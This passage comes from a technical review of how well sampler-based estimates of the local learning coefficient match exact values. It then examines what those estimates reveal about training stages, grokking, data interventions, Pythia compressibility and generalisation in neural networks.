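| SGNHT | Accurate | Similar accuracy, with more spread |
| RMSPropSGLD | Too high | Slightly too high, with more spread |
| AdamSGLD | Too high | Slightly too high, with more spread |

SGLD's shortfall at special solutions probably comes from slow exploration, because the momentum samplers target the same distribution and did not fall short. The prior and the finite sample size are unlikely causes, at least in the smallest case, a two-layer network of width 2 with all its weights at zero. Perfect sampling with these settings would give 1.49 there, and the exact value is 1.5. Raising the step size did not help SGLD much, because more chains then failed numerically.

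Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates from the adaptive samplers. Their versions of these samplers omit a correction term that exact sampling needs when the step size depends on the current weights, which may contribute to the overestimates.

SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall on the small networks, but the adaptive samplers did best at special solutions in the larger ones. For SGLD in networks of about 10 million weights, a significant fraction of chains failed at the step sizes that gave an average error near zero. Nobody knows whether the adaptive samplers also overestimate at generic solutions in large networks, because the exact values there are too hard to compute.

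These results are better than a user could expect on an ordinary network, because Hitchcock and Hoogland chose the step size by comparing estimates with the true values, which are unknown for an ordinary network. Small steps bias the estimate down and large steps bias it up, so some step size in between will usually give an average error of zero, though this may only mean that two errors cancel.

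Another uncertainty is the variance of the Gaussian noise in the benchmark's data, which the paper does not state. The baseline in the paper's formula is the loss on one batch of 500 examples, not on the full data set. For a network with ten layers of width 1,000 and a target of rank 250, the exact coefficient at a special solution is about 373,000. If the noise had variance ½, the value at which the paper's loss matches the log likelihood, the random error in this baseline would have a standard deviation of about 72,000, or 19% of the coefficient. The usual shortfall from measuring at the true weights would add another 7%. With a noise variance of 0.005, both errors would be negligible.

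### Getting the order right

Most interpretability work compares estimates with each other, for instance between checkpoints of one training run. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore also measured the order preservation rate, the fraction of network pairs that the estimates put in the correct order. They plot the rates but don't list the values. In the larger networks, the adaptive samplers had high rates over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. They also had good rates at step sizes too small for accurate estimates, so estimates that are all too low can still rank the networks well.

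But these networks are easy to rank by their coefficients because their widths differ so much. In the class with about 10 million weights, the widths range from 500 to 2,000, and the exact coefficient at a special solution is always between 0.26 and 0.47 times the squared width. Sorting the networks by width, without any sampling, would put more than 90% of pairs in the right order. A high rate of correctly ordered pairs in this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a sampler can rank checkpoints of one network, which all have the same width and may have coefficients that differ by only a few per cent.

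Hitchcock and Hoogland ran the closest test on a real model, though they had no exact values to compare against. They tracked the LLC of single attention heads in a four-layer language model, holding the other weights fixed. Unlike plain SGLD, RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over a range of step sizes. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed obviously, whereas SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate. In the linear networks, some of RMSPropSGLD's failed estimates were orders of magnitude above half the number of weights, which is the upper limit for an exact LLC.

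### Why no theorem guarantees the result

Proofs that SGLD converges usually assume that the gradient of the log posterior grows no faster than linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of an N-layer linear network is, with probability one, a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights. Its gradient has degree 2N − 1, so it grows linearly only if N = 1.

A more flexible condition requires a function with bounded second derivatives that bounds the squared gradient from above everywhere, up to a constant factor. Such a function grows at most quadratically, while the squared gradient has degree 4N − 2, so again only N = 1 qualifies. This is also the only case where the network has no degenerate minima.

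Proving convergence on a bounded region would be easier, but it would not explain these experiments, because the Gaussian localising prior has no boundary. Hitchcock and Hoogland think the main open question is what determines the region a chain effectively samples.

### Step size and burn-in

The accuracy of the estimate depends partly on how far the chain has time to move, since it takes longest to reach its normal spread in the flattest directions. The table shows how much of the exact ½ a direction contributes to the estimate, for a quadratic loss with the settings Lau and colleagues used for their largest networks.

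| Curvature | Average over all 50,000 steps | Last 10% only | Infinitely long chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 29% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 4% | 7% | 99% |

Discarding the early steps, as Lau and colleagues did, helps, but it cannot recover directions the chain has barely begun to explore. With these settings, the chain's limited length makes a direction of curvature 0.01 count half. The prior alone would have that effect only at a curvature of about 0.000014.

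The benchmark networks avoid most of this problem. To keep the sampling numerically stable, Hitchcock and Hoogland generated weight matrices whose nonzero singular values all lie between 0.37 and 2.7, so most directions are either clearly curved or flat to second order. A trained network may have many directions in between, and the same settings would miss much of their contribution.

Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the loss stops rising, since the estimate can be far too low even when the loss is rising only slowly. To choose the step size, they calculate how often MALA would have accepted the chain's steps, and aim for 90% to 95%. A lower rate indicates numerical error and means the steps should be smaller, although their paper mistakenly says the opposite. They used one step size for all networks of the same size, but the acceptance rates still varied widely among those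 networks.

### Negative estimates

The estimate is negative whenever the average sampled loss is below the baseline. This can happen when training stopped on a slope, the case Cai worked out, or when the chain starts at a local minimum but moves into a region of lower loss. Smaller steps, a shorter chain or a stronger prior make this less likely, but each also means the chain explores less of the surrounding region.

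In their image-classifier experiments, Lau and colleagues used the same sampler settings for all networks in a comparison. They removed negative and diverged estimates by hand and report that these were too rare to change the curves. Removing them is reasonable if they occur at random, but it could bias a comparison if one kind of training produces more of them.

Noise from small batches can also make an estimate negative, especially if the true coefficient is small. With a million data points, an LLC of 1 corresponds to a rise in average loss of only 0.000014. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 across examples, averaging 5,000 batches of 500 leaves a random error of about 46 in the LLC estimate. An error of that size is negligible for a coefficient of 373,000 but makes a coefficient of 1 undetectable.

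In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), the estimate was stable at 147 ± 2 when the sampler could change all the weights in one block of a small trained network. When it could change only the weights of one inactive unit, the estimate was negative, and no choice of settings fixed this. The paper instead derives coefficients for single directions from the shape of the loss, and these are fractions such as 1/6. A value that small would be very hard to detect by sampling, though batch noise may not be the only reason for the failure.

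### Nonlinear and polynomial networks

Exact values are also available for a few networks with nonlinear units. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* applies its algorithm to networks that raise each unit's output to a fixed power. Every layer uses the same 2 × 2 matrix, whose entries are polynomials in two parameters, and the measurement is at the point where both parameters are zero. The paper compares the exact values with SGLD estimates from five chains of 10,000 steps, with γ = 1. For networks that square each output, the results were:

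| Layers | Exact LLC | SGLD estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75% |

With third and fourth powers, the estimates were also too low in every run that did not fail. The paper used one set of sampler settings and notes that estimates are sensitive to them, so better tuning would probably reduce the errors.

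The chains were probably too short for the deeper networks. With five layers, the leading term of the loss is the 62nd power of the sum of the two parameters. For inputs of size about 1 and a dataset of a thousand to a million points, this term stays negligible until the sum reaches roughly 0.83 to 0.92. On a flat surface, a chain of 10,000 steps of size 10⁻⁵ moves the sum by only about 0.45. Errors this large did not appear in deep linear networks, because their coefficients never depend on such high-order terms.

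The SGLD estimates still ranked the networks well, putting 60 of the 63 pairs with different exact values in the correct order. The three mistakes all involved pairs whose exact values differed by less than a factor of 1.5. Here too the exact values cover a wide range, with the largest 40 times the smallest.

Other exact results could be used to test the estimates but have not been yet. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* covers networks with power activations more generally. Let d be the number of weights minus the number of symmetry dimensions. For most solutions, changing the weights can change the network's function in d independent ways, and the coefficient is exactly d/2. Where the function can change in only r independent ways, the paper proves that the coefficient is at most (d + r)/4, provided the network has not collapsed to a smaller architecture.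 The paper does not run a sampler.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives bounds for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations, including swish, a smooth relative of the rectified linear unit. For a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and a target of zero, the bound is 2 and the exact value is 3/2. For networks with a single input, the bounds match the exact values Aoyagi had found for several activations.

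A demanding test among those cases would be a network with one input, one output and 100 hyperbolic tangent units, with all 200 weights set to zero and a target that is also zero. The exact LLC there is 5, compared with 100 for a regular model with 200 parameters. Kurumadani compares the bounds with earlier exact results, not with sampler estimates, and leaves their practical use to future work.

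## What the estimates show about complexity in trained networks

Nobody knows the exact LLC of an image classifier or a large language model, so researchers test the estimates for these networks indirectly, for example by checking whether they move in the expected direction when the training settings change. Lau and colleagues find the estimates useful mainly for comparing networks that are as similar as possible.

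Some errors don't affect a comparison between networks. If every estimate is 30% too low, or every estimate is 500 too low, the ranking is still right. Lakkapragada estimated the LLC of two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a middle layer of width r. The theoretical value is 100r − 0.5r², and the curve fitted to the estimates was 87.3r − 0.429r². Its coefficients are about 13% too small, but it has the right shape.

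But the sampler's errors also depend on the curvature of the loss, on the scale of the weights and on whether training reached a minimum. Two networks with the same architecture and the same sampler settings can differ in all of these.

### Training settings and test accuracy

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and varied one training setting at a time, with five random seeds for each value.

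| Varied | Values | Held fixed | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | five, from 0.005 to 0.2 | batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| Batch size | seven, from 16 to 1,024 | learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | ten, from 0 to 0.9 | learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss fell to nearly zero in most runs, so it could not distinguish the networks. The results for learning rate and batch size held when Lau and colleagues repeated those experiments with a momentum of 0.9. The shared sampler settings for each set of experiments came from a single calibration run.

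The pattern is consistent and would be expected if these settings push training towards simpler solutions, but a change in the scale of the weights could also produce it. ResNet18 normalises the outputs of its layers, so the gradient for such a layer is perpendicular to its weights. Each step of plain gradient descent therefore lengthens the weights, adding the square of the step's length to their squared length. Higher learning rates and noisier gradients lengthen the weights faster. Longer weights lower the estimate but not the exact LLC. With the short chains in this study, doubling a layer's weights would cut the contribution of a direction with curvature 1 from 0.46 to 0.24.

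The training loss could have a similar effect. When a classifier fits almost perfectly, the curvature of its cross-entropy loss is roughly proportional to the loss itself. A network with a training loss of 0.001 can therefore have a tenth of the curvature of one with a loss of 0.01, a difference in loss that is hard to see on a plot. A direction whose curvature falls from 1 to 0.1 contributes 0.12 to the estimate instead of 0.46. This matters most for the learning-rate experiment, because a higher learning rate reaches a lower loss in 30,000 steps. The batch-size experiment is less likely to be affected, since all its runs used the same learning rate and number of steps.

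Another experiment is evidence against the first explanation. Lau and colleagues added a penalty on the squared length of the weights, at six strengths from 0 to 0.1, and stronger penalties gave lower estimates. Shorter weights should have raised the curvature and the estimates. But this experiment has a different bias. Training minimised the cross-entropy plus the penalty, while the sampler used the cross-entropy alone, which still has a slope at the trained weights, so the sampler drifts down it. With the strongest penalty and a weight vector of length 1, the drift alone would lower the estimate by about 40, and this effect grows with the square of the penalty strength.

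So the estimates probably respond to something that regularisation changes, but we can't tell from these experiments whether it is the number of weight directions that affect the loss, the scale of the weights or how far training had progressed. Dividing the weights of each normalised layer by their norm before sampling, and comparing networks at equal training loss, would help separate these explanations.

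Entropy-SGD is designed to minimise the local free energy instead of the loss, so it should end at weights with a lower LLC than ordinary gradient descent does. Lau and colleagues tested this prediction in a smaller experiment, training a network with 1.9 million weights on MNIST 80 times with each optimiser. Entropy-SGD gave lower estimates, though all the estimates were around 1,000 and varied little between runs with the same optimiser. The prediction was fairly safe, because entropy-SGD works by sampling around the current weights and so lowers nearly the same quantity that the estimator measures.

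### Stages within one training run

Checkpoints from one run share an architecture and a data set, and researchers can keep the sampler settings fixed too. Hoogland and colleagues used estimates from such checkpoints to divide the training of small transformers into stages. According to Carroll, a co-author, in-context learning (the ability to pick up a pattern from the text in the prompt) emerges in discrete stages, which researchers can find from the local geometry of the loss without knowing what to look for in the model or the data. Cullen and colleagues add that changes in the curves correspond to new linguistic abilities and help to show when certain circuits start to form.

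Finding a stage requires only the shape of the curve, so a constant offset or factor does no harm. The very coarse resolution of these estimates is therefore less of a problem here than it would be for a count of dimensions. A bias that changes during training, however, can distort the shape. For example, if the weights of a normalised layer grow by 10%, the contributions of its directions well below the threshold curvature fall by 17%. The curve could then level off because this fall cancels out the contributions of newly used directions, and the stage would seem to end at the wrong point.

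Such a bias seems unlikely to produce stages that line up with abilities measured in other ways. I am more cautious about the exact boundaries of the stages, which can be tested. Wang and Murfet retrained that study's language model, a two-layer attention-only transformer with about 3 million weights, after changing how much certain tokens counted in the loss. They chose tokens that engage the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Induction heads hardly formed when these tokens were removed from the loss, and formed sooner when the tokens were counted two or four times. If a stage in the LLC curve marks the formation of this circuit, it should vanish in the first case and come earlier in the others.

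### Grokking

In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and only much later, often suddenly, starts to generalise. Cullen and colleagues studied this in networks that learn to add two numbers modulo 53. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their input, and was trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs. Over 100 random seeds, the average LLC estimate rose to a peak, then declined as accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply and training accuracy stayed about the same. The sampler used only training data, but the estimate still reflected a change that training loss and accuracy did not. The same pattern appeared with other moduli, widths, learning rates and weight penalties.

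These networks used a squared-error loss, which avoids the problem with cross-entropy, but the scale of the weights can still change during training. Cullen and colleagues therefore compared the estimate with the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions. The two rose and fell together until the end of the transition, so the estimate added little information beyond the trace up to that point. Afterwards the estimate kept falling until it levelled off, while the trace began to rise.

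This divergence shows that the estimator measures something other than total curvature, but it can arise without the higher-order degeneracy that distinguishes the exact LLC. At the settings used, nβ = 30 and γ = 5, a hundred directions of curvature 1 give a trace of 100 and an estimate of 43. If eighty of them become flat and the other twenty reach curvature 10, the trace doubles to 200 and the estimate falls to about 10. A count of directions with curvature above a threshold is enough to explain the result, and such a count may well be a suitable measure here.

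Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall as a move from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a generalising one with a low LLC. Their formulas do not support this ranking, since for these networks they give at most 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for the generalising one. These values are hard to compare, because the formula for the memorising solution treats the hidden layer's weights as fixed.

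The second formula also cannot hold at this width. It equals half the number of independent ways the network's function can change, with that number taken to be 161,792. But a function with 53 outputs on 2,809 input pairs can change in at most 148,877 independent ways. Cullen and colleagues describe the formula as a generic reference value that trained networks may fall below. Their experiments show that the final estimate grows linearly with the modulus and the width, but they don't test whether its value is right.

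Lakkapragada tried to predict how long grokking takes from the drop in free energy between the memorising and the generalising network. By analogy with the Arrhenius law in chemistry, the waiting time should grow exponentially with this drop. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Among these, a larger drop went with a longer wait, but the fit explained little of the variation. The analogy is also imperfect, because the Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference in free energy between them, and Lakkapragada leaves estimating barriers to future work. A second test, on 60 very small networks known as toy models of superposition, was inconclusive because the slope changed sign with the method for deciding when a transition had happened.

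Lakkapragada's analysis left out the 332 networks that never grokked, which could be more informative than the 168 that did. If the LLC estimate also peaks and falls in networks that continue to memorise, that pattern is not a sign of generalisation.

### Changing the data to change the solution

Wang and Murfet went beyond correlation, using a task in which transformers judge whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data contained no incorrectly nested sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. Accuracy on the missing sequences is close to 1 if the network learned to check nesting and close to 0 if it learned to count.

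Between solutions with equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC, so Wang and Murfet estimated how giving each training sequence more weight would change the LLC at each solution. They then generated more sequences of the two types with the largest differences, both of which both rules reject. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have an extra pair of either opening or closing brackets, and for most of their length more brackets have been closed than opened.

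They computed the estimates for 15 existing networks on each data set, and then trained 100 new networks on each.

| Training data | Estimate for nesting networks | Estimate for counting networks | Mean accuracy of new networks on the missing sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | much higher | hardly changed | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | much lower | somewhat lower | 0.497 |

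With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 new networks learned to count. This result is the best evidence so far that differences between estimates can predict what training will do. The comparison is also better controlled than the others. Wang and Murfet evaluated the same weights on different data, so the scale of the weights cannot explain the change.

The second intervention worked, but not for the predicted reason. The added sequences should have raised the estimate for the counting networks and instead lowered both estimates. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for their linear approximation. Alternatively, the networks may have classified many of the new sequences with high confidence, which lowers the average curvature of a cross-entropy loss.

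Both times, the gap between the two estimates moved in the intended direction, and so did the new networks. With only two interventions, this could still be luck. The added sequences might also have influenced training directly, perhaps by giving a network more practice at exact counting. The LLC would then have changed alongside the outcome without causing it. Wang and Murfet say it is still a hypothesis that gradient descent finds the solutions the posterior favours.

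### Compressing Pythia

A network with a low LLC needs less precision in its weights, so it should be easier to compress. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* tests this on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. The main experiment covers models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps.

The compression method rounds each weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values, within a range chosen to keep the loss low. The measure of compressibility is the smallest number of intervals at which the loss rises by no more than 0.5. For each model, this number increased roughly in a straight line with the LLC estimate, with R² of at least 0.98. The fits leave out some checkpoints, and the paper chose the tolerance of 0.5 because the loss curves bend there. Other tolerances gave similar curves.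 Other ways of damaging the models gave weaker results:

| Change to the weights | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | more intervals needed as the estimate rises, but a worse linear fit |
| Replacing matrices with low-rank versions | mostly harder as the estimate rises; levels off late in training for the largest model |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | models mostly tolerate less as the estimate rises |
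| The same amount of noise on every weight | no simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | loss curves too irregular to compare |

The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities rise during training. The paper also plots compressibility against the number of training steps, and the curves look much the same, so any measure that grows smoothly over a run could fit about as well. A harder test would compare the compressibility of models that have the same number of training steps but different LLC estimates, for example because they were trained on different data.

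The theory behind the experiment doesn't account for the numbers either. In theory, a model with d weights needs (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight to keep the loss within ε of its minimum. At ε = 0.5 the logarithm is 1, and λ is at most d/2, so no model should need more than half a bit per weight. The largest Pythia model, with an LLC of 300, should need 0.00000004 bits, but the rounding scheme uses at least two. The formula gives too few bits because its derivation drops the constant factor in the volume law, which depends on the curvature and the range of the weights. The formula also makes the number of bits linear in λ, whereas in the experiment the linear relationship is for the number of intervals, which is two to the power of the number of bits.

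A simpler explanation of the correlation is that rounding and sampling both disturb all the weights at once. The sampler disturbed them a great deal. The estimates are in the hundreds, and with nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the loss at the sampled weights was on average 3.3 per token above that of the trained model. At 300 the difference would be 10, close to the total loss of 10.8 for a model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens. The estimates therefore describe how quickly a model breaks down under large disturbances, which is useful for compression but has little to do with the shape of the loss close to the minimum. This explanation is incomplete, because equal noise on every weight should then have given one of the clearest relations, and it gave the least clear. The paper's tentative explanation is that the size of the weights changes. Its sampler also scaled the steps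 separately for each weight, so it did not disturb them equally.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* cites estimates in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights as a sign that the values are unrealistic. It also says that the effect of the temperature is not fully understood, so it compares only checkpoints of the same model, on the hypothesis that this effect does not distort such comparisons.

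Comparisons between Pythia models of different sizes would be much riskier. The sampler's step size fell from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.000003 for the largest, and the sampler took half as many steps for the largest. Without the separate scaling, a weight with no effect on the loss would have moved about 0.058 from its trained value in the smallest model and 0.017 in the largest. A larger model could get a lower estimate just because the sampler explored less.

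### Does a low LLC mean a simple function?

Even if the estimates were perfect, it would still be unclear what a low value implies about the function a network computes. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, is sceptical that the theory explains why neural networks generalise. Bayesian learning favours functions that an architecture can produce from a large volume of weight settings. That leads to good generalisation only if those functions also tend to be the right ones for real problems, and the theory does not explain why they should be.

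Lau and colleagues accept much of this, including Skalse's point that it would be circular to explain a preference for simple functions by a preference for low LLC, since the LLC defines simplicity relative to the architecture. Their example is the one-weight model that blends the identity with a random lookup table. The lookup table has an LLC of 1/16, compared with 1/2 for the identity. If the two functions agreed on all of the training data, the posterior odds in favour of the lookup table would grow like n^(7/16), reaching about 20 to 1 at a thousand data points, apart from a constant factor. If the identity fitted better by 0.01 per data point, it would overtake the lookup table at about 240 points. The architecture's bias therefore matters most where two solutions fit the data about equally well, as in the bracket task.

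They also argue that the example is contrived. In a real network, the weights define an algorithm and are closer to source code than to a dial between two ready-made functions. They suggest, as a direction for future work, that the LLC of neural networks may therefore reflect some notion of complexity that depends little on the architecture.

The limited evidence suggests that LLC estimates depend on a network's architecture as well as the function it learns. In the experiments by Cullen and colleagues, networks of every width learned modular addition, but the final estimate grew in proportion to the width, even though the networks may all have learned the same function. Lakkapragada mentions an unpublished test on a sine-wave problem in which a wide network meant to memorise the data had a lower estimate than a linear model built from the right waves. Sampler error could partly explain both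 results, but the exact LLC also depends on the architecture, so there is no reason to expect better estimates to remove the effect. For now, a lower estimate is a reason to call one network simpler than another only if they have the same architecture.

### Evidence and generalisation

Lotfi and colleagues found that a model with higher evidence can generalise worse. The normal-mean model shows why. The free energy is the sum of the losses on each data point when the model predicts it from the earlier ones, so it includes the first few predictions, which depend heavily on the prior. If we leave out the terms that depend on the observed values, the first data point adds 0.35 to the complexity penalty under a prior variance of 1 and 3.45 under a variance of 1,000. The next 49 points together add 1.62 and 1.96, and the 51st adds 0.0097 and 0.0099. The evidence is then 31 times higher under the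 narrow prior, but the two models predict new data almost equally well.

This argument doesn't apply directly to the LLC. In one of Lau and colleagues' experiments, all the ResNet18 networks have the same evidence under a common prior, so the evidence cannot explain why their test accuracies differ.

In Bayesian learning, when predictions are averaged over the whole posterior, their expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by about λ/n, where λ is the LLC. A reply in the discussion of *My criticism of singular learning theory* points out that the test error of a single trained network is more like Watanabe's Gibbs generalisation error, the average error of single parameters drawn from the posterior. The Gibbs error depends on the singular fluctuation as well as on λ, so two solutions with the same LLC can generalise differently even in theory.

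The predicted effect is also small. With 50,000 training images, a difference of 100 in the LLC changes the expected test loss by 0.002, which would hardly show in the test accuracy. The differences in LLC would have to be in the thousands for λ/n to explain much of what Lau and colleagues observed. They write that it is unknown whether the connection with generalisation holds outside Bayesian learning, and training by gradient descent is not Bayesian.

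The LessWrong post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises the more basic objection that singular learning theory is exact in the limit of infinite data, but neural networks have so many dimensions that its errors at realistic sample sizes could be enormous. The limit also requires exact singularities, whereas a real network may have directions that are only nearly flat. This objection applies only partly to LLC estimates, because they measure the loss at a finite resolution, where nearly flat directions count as flat. But the formulas λ/n and λ log n use the exact coefficient. A sampler run at nβ = 30 returns a different number, and there is no theorem for predicting how well a network will generalise from that number.
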